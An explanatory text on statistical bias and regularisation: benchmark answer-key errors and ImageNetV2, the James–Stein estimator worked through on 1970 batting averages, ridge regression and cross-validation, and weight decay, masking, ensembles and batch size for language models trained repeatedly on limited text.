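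*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason why the matched version was harder than its designers intended. The paper compares the matching to a test on coins. Suppose one pile contains only coins that always land heads, and a second contains fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and picks those from the second pile that gave ten heads, about one in 1,024. Their record matches the first pile's, but they are still fair coins. Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are subject to the same kind of luck. Many of the Flickr candidates were poor pictures of their class, and some got into the new test set because they happened to be shown to generous workers.

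When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture, the original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to pictures with several valid labels, which are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that nearly half of ImageNetV2's images have two or more labels. This explanation probably overlaps with the one based on selection frequency, since workers may well hesitate over a cluttered picture. The two shares of the drop therefore can't simply be added together.

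Wrong or missing labels are unlikely to explain all of the extra errors on ImageNetV2. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of their model's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 53 were real, close to the 56% on the original set. If labels had caused all of the extra errors, the share of real mistakes should have been clearly lower on ImageNetV2.

The researchers were trying to avoid a distribution shift, but a modest difference in how they selected pictures still lowered the models' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. An opponent trying to fool the models can choose far worse inputs.

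### Faulty questions in tests of language models

The answer keys for language model tests also contain mistakes. When scores on a test reach about 95%, developers often assume that the remaining errors are faults in the test and move on to a harder one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption for fifteen older tests. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. A score of 100% should be possible on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks.

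For most of the fifteen tests, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. In a sample of 300 school arithmetic problems from a set called SVAMP, 27 were removed and the answers to three more were corrected. One problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the listed answer was 2.

But on most of the cleaned tests, no model from January 2025 scored 100%. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" refers to the pen instead of the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Newer models may no longer make these mistakes. The method misses any faulty question for which every model's answer matched the key.

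The testing company Vals AI stopped running new models on MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, because scores had levelled off. Its *MATH 500* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. These differences are well within what chance could produce on 500 problems. The scores alone don't show whether the models or the answer key is wrong on the remaining 4%.

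Programming benchmarks can mark correct solutions as wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software problem and runs automatic tests on its solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which the news site The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. A model can pass a faulty test if it was trained on the expected solution, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

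FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, also contained errors. Epoch keeps the problems private so that models can't train on them, which also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a corrected version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. When the hardest level first appeared in July 2025, it had 50 problems and the best score was about 5%. It now has 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this level and then solved the last problem that no model had solved.

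A model can therefore get the top score on a very hard test once the test is sound. Its true error rate on similar problems is still uncertain, because a perfect score on 43 problems is compatible with an error rate of nearly 7%.

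## Eighteen batting averages: how a worse fit to the data predicts better

A score on 43 problems depends partly on luck, and so does a baseball player's record early in the season. A *batting average* is the share of a player's at-bats (roughly, his turns to hit) that end in a hit. A few weeks into the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in 45 at-bats, an average of .400, and Thurman Munson had 8 in 45, or .178. Over the rest of the season, Clemente hit .346 and Munson hit .316. The obvious forecast, that each player would continue at his early rate, fits the early record exactly but was too high for Clemente and far too low for Munson.

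In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used eighteen players' batting averages to test the *James–Stein estimator*, which Willard James and Charles Stein had published in 1961. The estimator moves every player's average towards the group average, so by design it does not fit the data exactly.

### Predicting the rest of the season

Efron and Morris started with Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to make the test harder for the method. They then added the 17 other players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats. The simple form of the rule needs equal numbers of at-bats, so that luck affects every average about equally. They checked the predictions against the rest of the season, in which each player had between 70 and 586 further at-bats.

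If y is a player's early average and ȳ is the average of the group, the estimate is

ȳ + c × (y − ȳ), where c = 1 − (k − 3)σ² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here k is the number of players, σ² is the variance that luck adds to each average, and the sum runs over all the players. The group average was .265. If each at-bat is an independent draw with that chance of a hit, σ² is 0.265 × 0.735 / 45, or 0.00433, which is a standard deviation of 66 points (thousandths). The sum of squares was 0.0825, so c is 1 − 15 × 0.00433 / 0.0825, or about 0.21. The Stanford course notes *STATS 50 Regression to the mean* give c as .212.

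Each estimate therefore keeps about a fifth of the player's distance from the group average. Clemente's estimate is .265 + .212 × .135, or .294.

The data justify such heavy shrinkage. If all eighteen players had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a sum of squares of about 17 × 0.00433, or 0.074. The actual sum was only slightly larger, so most of the differences between the early averages were probably due to luck.

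In their own calculation, Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that luck had the same variance for good and poor hitters. This changed the estimates by a few points at most. Six of the eighteen players illustrate how the estimates compared with later batting averages.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
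| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

The James–Stein estimate was closer than the early average for 15 of the 18 players. On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the estimates, a reduction of 71%. The statistician John Tukey had said at a meeting in 1972 that the method would reduce error by no more than 10% in practice.

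*Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives total squared errors, in ordinary batting averages, of 0.077 for the early averages and 0.022 for the estimates. Adding up the rounded figures in the 1975 paper gives 0.075 and 0.022. The early averages typically missed by about 65 points and the estimates by about 35.

We can test other values of c on the same figures. The middle column below is the total squared distance between the predictions and the early averages, which measures how badly the predictions fit the data. The last column is the total squared error over the rest of the season.

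| c | Misfit to the first 45 at-bats | Error over the rest of the season |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (early averages) | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.052 |
| 0.6 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| 0 (group average for everyone) | 0.083 | 0.024 |

As the fit gets worse, the predictions improve until c is about 0.2, which is the value the formula gave without using the later results. The last row shows that predicting .265 for every player would have worked nearly as well as the James–Stein estimator. Most of the gain in this example came from relying less on each player's 45 at-bats, and only a small part came from choosing the right amount to rely on them.

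### Bias and variance

To see why a worse fit can predict better, suppose a player with a fixed ability t could start the season many times. Each start would give a different early average and so a different prediction. Call the average of all these predictions p̄. The error of any one prediction then splits into three parts:

outcome − prediction = (outcome − t) + (t − p̄) + (p̄ − prediction).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average to zero. The first part is luck in the rest of the season, which averages zero and has nothing to do with the early at-bats. The third part averages zero over the many starts by the definition of p̄, and the middle part is constant. That leaves

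expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

*Noise* is the luck in the outcome, which no prediction can remove. *Bias* is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and *variance* measures how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another. Duarte and colleagues give the same decomposition for models with inputs, and also average each term over the inputs.

Luck over the rest of the season should add about 0.013 to the total error of any set of predictions, more than half of the James–Stein total. The early averages have no bias, but their variance is 0.00433 per player, or 0.078 for all eighteen. Fixing c at 0.212 would almost eliminate this variance by multiplying it by c² (0.045), but it would also bias the predictions towards the group average.

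A single number is enough to work through the trade. Suppose the true value is 1, and a measurement of it has no bias and a variance of 0.5. The estimate is the measurement multiplied by c. Its average is c, so its bias is 1 − c, and its variance is 0.5c². Its expected squared error is

0.5c² + (1 − c)².

With c = 1 the error is 0.5, all of it variance. The lowest point is where the slope, c − 2(1 − c), equals zero, which gives c = 2/3. The variance there is 0.222 and the squared bias 0.111, so the error is 0.333, a third less than before. (Predicting a new measurement with the same noise would add 0.5 to both errors.)

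A small amount of shrinkage lowers the variance much more than it raises the squared bias. At c = 0.99 the variance has fallen by about 0.01, but the squared bias is only 0.0001, because it grows with the square of 1 − c. Each further reduction in c adds more squared bias than the last. At c = 1/3 the error is back at 0.5, the same as for the plain measurement, and at c = 0 it is 1, twice as large.

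But the best c depends on the true value, which nobody knows. If the true value were 10, the best c would be 100/100.5, or about 0.995, and multiplying by 2/3 would produce a large error.

### How the other players help

James and Stein found a way to estimate c from the data when several quantities are measured at once. If the players' abilities vary around a common average with variance A, the best c is A / (A + σ²). Nobody observes A directly, but the early averages vary because of both ability and luck, so their spread estimates A + σ². The estimator puts that estimate into the formula. For the eighteen players, Efron and Morris estimated that the standard deviation of ability was 0.514 times that of luck. If abilities had differed far more, the early averages would have been more spread out and c would have been closer to 1.

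When the averages are unusually close together, c can become negative, and the formula then gives the lowest estimates to the players with the highest averages. Replacing a negative c with zero fixes this and lowers the expected error further.

The theorem doesn't assume that the players' abilities follow any pattern. For at least three quantities measured with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the rule always has a lower expected total squared error than the measurements, whatever the true values are. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, recalls that the "always" was what shocked statisticians. The original rule moves the measurements towards a guess made in advance. If the rule instead moves them towards their own average, as in the baseball example, the guarantee requires at least four quantities.

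The guaranteed saving can be very small, though. Efron and Morris give an upper bound on the expected total error in units of the luck variance:

k − (k − 3)² / (k − 3 + D),

where D is the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their average, in the same units. The early averages have an expected error of k, or 18. If all the players were equally good, D would be zero and the bound would be 3. If the true values typically lay ten luck standard deviations from their average, D would be 1,800 and the guaranteed saving would be only 0.7%. Combining eighteen unrelated quantities is therefore safe in theory but nearly useless, unless they happen to lie close together.

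Batting averages meet the conditions only approximately, and one season is a single sample, affected by chance. But Efron and Morris chose the players by a rule that did not depend on the later results, and they report that they considered no other examples for the paper.

### From batting averages to ridge regression

The shrinkage factor of 0.212 gives the same estimate as adding 167 imaginary at-bats at the group average to each player's record. Clemente's 18 hits in 45 become about 62 hits in 212, which is .294 again. For a player with 450 real at-bats, the same 167 imaginary ones would give a factor of 0.73, so his record would count for much more. Matching the record exactly does badly here because the record is short, so the example doesn't show that exact fits do badly in general.

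Efron and Morris analyzed data from a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, that tested 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The amount of data varied between cities. Two cities had infection rates about 30% below what their residents' ages would predict, but the standard error was 18 percentage points for the first city's rate and about 6 for the second's. Efron and Morris estimated that the rate was 8% below the prediction in the first city and 23% below in the second.

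*Ridge regression* applies the same idea to models with many inputs. It finds the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − prediction)² + λ × Σw²,

where the prediction is each input times its weight, added up. The first sum runs over the training examples and the second over the weights. This is the penalty from the spam filter, with squared error as the loss. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary *least squares*, the closest fit that a linear model can reach. The corresponding method for neural networks is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step.

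With a single input x, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ).

The least-squares weight is Σxy / Σx². Ridge regression multiplies that weight by s / (s + λ), where s = Σx², and this factor is below 1 whenever λ is positive. The earlier hand calculation is an example of this. With s = 2, a true weight of 1 and noise of variance 1 in y, the least-squares weight has a variance of 1/2. A penalty of λ = 1 then gives the best factor, 2/3. A penalty of 4 gives a factor of 1/3, which is no better than no penalty, and any larger penalty is worse.

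With several inputs, the shrinkage applies to combinations of weights. Suppose "unclaimed" and "prize" nearly always occur together in an office's emails. The data determine the sum of their two weights well, because many emails contain both words, but determine the difference poorly, because few contain just one. Least squares may then give weights of 50 and −48 because of a handful of odd emails. The penalty hardly changes the sum, for which s is large, but it pulls the difference, for which s is small, nearly to zero, leaving both weights close to 1. Ridge regression shrinks the poorly measured combinations most, and this can raise an individual weight, as it does here from −48 to about 1.

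In 1970 Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proved that some positive penalty always gives a lower expected squared error in the weights than least squares. The proof extends the observation that a little shrinkage is almost free. For one combination of weights with true value a, where σ² is now the noise variance of a single training example, the expected squared error is

(σ²s + λ²a²) / (s + λ)².

The first term in the numerator comes from variance and the second from bias. As λ increases from zero, the variance falls immediately, while the squared bias starts with a slope of zero. The error keeps falling until λ reaches σ²/a². This limit differs between combinations, and any penalty below the smallest limit reduces the error for every combination.

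The theorem doesn't specify how large the penalty should be, because the limits depend on σ² and the true weights. It also assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is independent with equal variance, and that the data determine a unique least-squares solution. The last condition fails when a model has more weights than examples, and for some such models the best penalty is zero or negative.

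The *lasso* penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which Efron calls an extreme form of shrinkage.

### Choosing the strength by cross-validation

We can't use training error to choose λ, because a penalty of zero always fits the training data at least as well as any other. A validation set avoids this problem, but when there are few examples, setting some aside leaves even fewer for training, and the chosen λ may depend on which ones we set aside.

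*Cross-validation* uses every example for both training and measuring error, at different times. An office with 1,000 training emails could split them at random into ten groups of 100. For each candidate value of λ, it trains a filter on nine groups and measures the error on the tenth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. It averages the ten errors, picks the λ with the lowest average, and trains the final filter on all 1,000 emails with that λ. Trying eight values takes 80 rounds of training, plus one for the final filter.

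The smallest example can be worked by hand. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity are 3 and 1, and the estimate is c times the average of the measurements used for training. With the 3 left out, the prediction is c and the squared error is (3 − c)². With the 1 left out, the prediction is 3c and the squared error is (1 − 3c)². The sum is 10 − 12c + 10c², which is lowest at c = 0.6. Fitting both measurements together gives c = 1. Two measurements are far too few to trust the answer, but the calculation shows how leaving data out can favour shrinkage when training error never does.

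When the penalty is too weak, the weights change a lot from one set of nine groups to the next, and this variance makes the error on the left-out group high. Too strong a penalty makes the ten filters nearly identical and all wrong in the same way, and the extreme case is forecasting .265 for every player.

As with the best of fifty filters, the winning λ's cross-validation error slightly underestimates its error on new data, so the office still needs a separate test set. Cross-validation also can't detect distribution shift, because all ten groups come from the same period. Because it minimises average error, it can select a penalty that improves most predictions slightly and makes a few much worse.

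### Clemente and the cost of a lower average error

Clemente's early average was 54 points too high, and Efron and Morris's estimate was 56 points too low. (The simple formula's .294 was 52 points too low.) Shrinking therefore barely changed the size of the error but reversed its direction. The estimates still ranked him first, but only four points ahead of Frank Robinson, whom he outhit by 48 points over the rest of the season.

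The bias formula shows that this was more than bad luck. If Clemente's true ability was .346, his average after 45 at-bats would be too high about as often as too low, but the shrunken estimate would be about 64 points too low on average, because it removes 79% of his 81-point lead over the group. With c fixed at 0.212, shrinking increases the expected squared error for any player whose ability is more than about 82 points from the group average, even though it reduced the error for the group as a whole. Clemente was close to that limit, which fits with the two forecasts missing by nearly the same amount.

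In the worst case, the James–Stein estimate for one of eighteen players has an expected squared error 4.6 times that of his early average. To reduce this risk, Efron and Morris tested limits on how far any estimate could move from the player's own early average. With a loose limit, Clemente's estimate rose to .334, 12 points too low, and the total error was slightly lower than with full shrinkage. With a tighter limit, his estimate was .351, 5 points too high. The tighter limit cuts the worst case from 4.6 to about 1.5 while keeping 80% of the expected saving, but in this season it raised the total error from two sevenths of the early averages' error, with full shrinkage, to one third.

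Much of the increase came from Munson. His early average of .178 was far below his ability, so his estimate needed the full shrinkage. It was .244 with full shrinkage, .233 with the loose limit and .218 with the tight one, against a later average of .316. Limiting the shrinkage means treating an extreme record as a sign of extreme ability, which was right for Clemente and wrong for Munson, and 45 at-bats are too few to tell the two cases apart.

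Clemente's earlier seasons had already shown that he was exceptional, so an estimate could move his average towards his own past record instead of the group's. Albert describes how Morris did something similar for Ty Cobb, who hit over .400 in three seasons. Morris moved each season's average towards a smooth curve through Cobb's whole career. In Albert's version of the analysis, there is a 76% chance that Cobb's true ability exceeded .400 in at least one season. With hundreds of at-bats a season and a suitable average to shrink towards, the method can still give an exceptional hitter a high estimate.

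With enough cases, the amount of shrinkage can also vary with the size of the measurement. Efron discusses a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy men to find the few genes with large differences. Each gene has a score that measures the difference, with noise of variance 1, and most of the true differences are probably zero or close to it. The James–Stein factor is 0.224, so a gene with a score of 4 gets an estimate of only 0.9 and barely stands out from the rest. A more flexible method, which uses the shape of the whole distribution of scores, moves scores between −1 and 1 almost to zero but estimates 2.6 for a score of 4. It can do this because there are thousands of ordinary genes from which to learn how rarely chance alone produces a 4. Eighteen batting averages are too few to learn how often a .400 start comes from a player like Clemente.

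## Language models trained repeatedly on a limited text

Developers of language models used to have more text than they had the computing power to train on, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power spent on training grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. Developers who run short of text can train on the same text several times, but then overfitting becomes a problem again.

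A language model predicts text by giving each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Its loss on the token that actually follows is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The *training loss* is the average loss over the training text, and the *validation loss* is the average over text kept out of training. An average loss of 3.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 31, or a *perplexity* of about 31. The loss on new text cannot fall to zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

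### One pass and many passes

For each batch of training text, the computer calculates the loss and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. During the first pass, it calculates the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it. Unless the text contains duplicates, each batch therefore works as held-out data at that point, and the training loss is close to the loss on new text. The model can still learn accidental patterns from a passage, but the computer makes only one small adjustment for that passage before making thousands for other text.

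When a model starts its second pass over a text, its weights already retain some information about every passage. Training can then lower the loss on a passage by strengthening what the weights retained of its exact wording, even if this doesn't help the model predict any other text. The same can happen on every later pass, so the training loss keeps falling but is no longer a good measure of how well the model predicts new text.

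### Weight decay and early stopping

Let w be a weight in a network, g the slope of the loss with respect to w on the current batch, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Ordinary training replaces w with w − ηg. *Weight decay* of strength λ also shrinks the weight a little, so the new value is

(1 − ηλ) × w − ηg.

The ridge penalty leads to the same rule. Adding (λ/2) × Σw² to the loss adds λw to each weight's slope, so the new value is w − η(g + λw), which is the same expression rearranged. The two methods are no longer exactly equivalent with AdamW, the training method used in all the studies below, because AdamW rescales each weight's slope by the size of its recent slopes but does not rescale the shrinkage.

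The settings that Kim and colleagues found best for a model with 300 million parameters show how much difference the strength makes. With a decay of 1.6 and a peak learning rate of 0.003, each step at the peak shrinks the weights by 0.48%. One pass took about 800 steps. Suppose a single passage pushes some weight upwards once per pass. By the time the passage comes round again, only 2% of that push is left. With the usual decay of 0.1, 79% is left, and the pushes from successive passes add up. A weight that helps with passages throughout the text gets pushed at most steps and stays large in both cases. (The same shrinkage would also weaken a fact that the text states only once.)

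*Early stopping* has a similar effect, which is easiest to see in linear regression. With one input x, let s = Σx², and let ŵ be the least-squares weight. If training starts from zero and minimises half the squared error, each step closes a fraction ηs of the remaining gap to ŵ. After T steps the weight is

(1 − (1 − ηs)ᵀ) × ŵ.

The corresponding factor for ridge regression was s / (s + λ). After a few small steps, the early-stopping factor is about ηsT, and with a large penalty the ridge factor is about s/λ. Stopping after T steps therefore acts roughly like a penalty of 1/(ηT), which weakens as training continues. In the earlier example with s = 2, the best factor was 2/3, and five steps with a learning rate of 0.1 give a factor of 0.67.

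Early stopping also treats combinations of weights much as the ridge penalty does. Suppose s is 100 for the sum of the weights on "unclaimed" and "prize" and 1 for their difference. With a learning rate of 0.005, ten steps bring the sum within 0.1% of its least-squares value but move the difference only 5% of the way to its own.

For language models, early stopping mostly means choosing the number of passes over the training text. Kim and colleagues compared complete runs of different lengths, each with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. Comparing unfinished runs would have been misleading because the loss with strong weight decay fell more slowly for much of the run, then dropped quickly near the end and finished below the loss with weak decay.

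### Dropout, masking and ensembles

*Dropout* sets a random share p of a network's internal values to zero at each training step and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). The finished network uses all of its values. Because any value may be missing during training, the network does badly if it depends heavily on one of them. In linear regression with dropout on the inputs, the expected squared error for one example is

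(y − Σwx)² + (p / (1 − p)) × Σw²x².

The second term is the variance that the random zeros add to the prediction. It is a ridge penalty that is larger for weights on large inputs. Dropping half of the inputs makes the factor p/(1 − p) equal to 1, and dropping a tenth makes it 1/9.

*Random masking* hides some of the input tokens instead of internal values. If a spam filter trains on copies of the Hargreaves email with random words hidden, it will often have to classify the email without the name, so a large weight on the name helps it less. Masking also makes it harder for a language model to recognise a passage from its exact wording and continue it from memory.

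An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several models. Suppose K models make predictions that each have variance v, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the average is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the average of four models has 62.5% of the variance of one, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%. Averaging removes variance that comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the text. It does not remove the errors that the models share because they learned from the same text, and it leaves the bias unchanged. The formula is exact for squared error but only a guide for the loss of a language model.

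The models in an ensemble have to be trained separately. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as one large network, its loss was only 0.02 lower than a single model's. Averaging the weights of separately trained models, instead of their predictions, produced nearly random answers on benchmarks, probably because each model had ended up with a different arrangement of weights.

### Two hundred million tokens

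Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. The Chinchilla rule for single-pass training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so 200 million tokens would call for a model with only 10 million parameters.

The first experiments used the usual weight decay of 0.1. As the number of passes increased, the training loss of the 300-million-parameter model kept falling, but its validation loss eventually rose. Even with the learning rate and the number of passes tuned for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was about 3.75.

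The researchers then tuned the weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. Now every increase in size lowered the loss. Each size needed its own settings, because when the researchers used the smallest model's 0.8 throughout, larger models were no longer consistently better. A curve through the four tuned results gives

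loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. It predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat that limit. The best members for a large ensemble usually trained for twice as many passes as the best single model, with half the weight decay. One such member had a loss of 3.71 on its own, worse than the 3.57 of the best single model of that size, but eight of them together reached 3.32. This may be because averaging already reduces the variance, so each member can fit its text more closely and avoid some of the bias that strong weight decay would add.

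Kim and colleagues expressed the gains in terms of data by estimating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Largest models trained | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times as much text | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The last figure means that the standard recipe would need about a billion tokens to match what the combined recipe could get from 200 million. But no one has trained a model that achieves this. The figure comes from extending one set of curves to infinitely many models and another to infinitely large ones. The 3.75 figure is better evidence because it comes from a real ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, though it also relies on a fitted curve for the standard recipe. The estimated limit stayed above a factor of five in further experiments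 with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

Running eight models for every prediction takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the output of existing ones. They generated text with the eight-model ensemble and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on one part real text to nine parts generated text. Its loss was 3.36, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. Distillation worked even with a single model as the teacher. When the teacher's loss was 3.71, a student of the same size reached about 3.44 if the mixture included real text, but 4.07 if it trained on generated text alone.

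The researchers chose all these settings by validation loss, so they also ran three question-answering benchmarks, but only after the settings were final. The best ensemble beat the best model from the standard recipe by 9% on average.

### Adding masking and shrinking the batches

Several researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, do better on repeated text than models that predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the comparison was unfair because both kinds of model had been trained with a weight decay of 0.1. They reproduced the gap with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model had a loss of 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the loss to 3.48 for the diffusion model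 and 3.42 for the next-token model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two kinds perform about equally once both have enough weight decay.

They then tested whether masking adds anything to strong decay in an ordinary model. For each training passage, they made a copy with a random share of the tokens hidden, and had training minimise

(loss on the original passage) + λ × (loss on the masked copy),

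where λ sets the importance of the masked copy. The finished model works on unmasked text as usual. On 100 million tokens, masking lowered the loss at all five sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and with every one of five random seeds. The gain grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, whose loss went from 3.347 to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate that masking is worth about 1.3 times as much text.

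Masking requires extra computing at every step, but Xu and colleagues had already tuned the number of passes for the models without it, so spending that extra computing on more passes would probably not have helped those models. The evidence from benchmarks is weaker. The most striking result is on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where masking raised the model's score from 45% to 55%, but guessing gives 50%.

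Small batches also act as a form of regularisation. The slope from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the slope over the whole text, and this noise makes it harder for training to settle on a close fit. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The best batch size for all three models was about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, while public recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048 sequences. Reducing the batch from 512 to 64 sequences lowered the largest model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised its best number of passes from 8 to 20.

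With batches of 512, the training loss eventually fell below that of the smaller batches, but the validation loss stayed higher, as expected from overfitting. A model trained with batches of 16 also fitted the training text more closely than one trained with batches of 64 and did worse on new text, in this case because the many extra steps had more effect than the noise.

Min found that repeated text does less harm if it looks different each time. Cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass lowered the loss from 3.124 to 3.064 with batches of 512, but only from 2.977 to 2.971 with batches of 64, where noise was already limiting how closely the model fit the training data.

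Strong weight decay also mattered less with small batches. With batches of 64 sequences, a weight decay of 0.3 was best for both one pass and many. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Kim and colleagues, who also used batches of 64 but needed far stronger decay. They had a fifth as much text and repeated it in the same order on every pass, whereas Min reshuffled it. Reshuffling cannot fully explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues also reshuffled and still needed strong decay with 100 to 400 million tokens. No one has yet varied all these conditions in one experiment.

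Training with small batches also takes a long time, since each step must wait for the one before. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years to reach its best stopping point this way. Larger batches may be better under a deadline, but the run would then have to rely more on weight decay or masking to avoid fitting the text too closely.

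### When strong decay costs more than it saves

To measure both the benefit and the cost of strong weight decay, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They used between 50 million and 6 billion different tokens and up to 16 passes. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to runs like these, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The simplest of theirs is

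loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and D the total number of tokens including repeats. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The next two terms are the loss added by a small model and by too little training. These three terms form the Chinchilla law, in which repeated text counts the same as new text. The last term is the loss added by overfitting, and it disappears when R is zero.

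Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071. But it raised E from 1.84 to 2.05, and strong decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget when the models saw each text once. The fitted values give the following losses for a model with 250 million parameters.

| Training text | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens, one pass | 2.82 | 2.97 |
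| 100 million tokens, 16 passes | 3.94 | 3.42 |

In the first row, strong decay prevents almost no overfitting and adds 0.15 to the loss. In the second, it cuts the overfitting term from 0.86 to 0.27, which is far more than it costs elsewhere. (A more detailed version of the law, in which each repeat does more harm than the last, fits the data better.)

The law also predicts how much computing it takes before strong decay becomes the better choice. With 250 million different tokens, the predicted point is about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, enough to train a model with 350 million parameters for six passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training new models, using the size and number of passes calculated from the law for each setting. Near the predicted point, the two settings gave similar results. With three times as much computing, strong decay did better, with a perplexity of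 20.3 against 23.1 for the usual setting. With 500 million tokens, the results were again close at the predicted point, and with three times as much computing, strong decay reached 16.6 against 18.2.

Raising the decay further, to 3.0, nearly eliminated the overfitting term but raised E to 2.79. With 400 million tokens, 3.0 was not the best choice at any budget in the study. These values don't carry over directly to other training setups, because each step shrinks the weights by the decay multiplied by the learning rate. Lovelace and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002, so their decay of 1.0 shrinks the weights by 0.02% per step, compared with 0.48% for Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model.

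Training for fewer passes over the text can reduce overfitting without stronger weight decay. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and others proposed a law in which repeated text gradually loses its value but never does harm, and they recommended small models trained for many passes. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. They trace the disagreement to coefficients that Muennighoff's group took from another group's experiments, and show that the recommendation reverses when those coefficients are refit to the 2023 study's data. They also trained two models on 500 million tokens with equal computing. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the setup recommended under the 2023 law, which had 950 million parameters and seven passes.

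The largest model in these tests had five billion parameters, and Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted exponents may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies train. Within the tested range, strong decay helps when a model is large for its text and trains on it many times, but it hurts when a developer has enough fresh text to train in a single pass.

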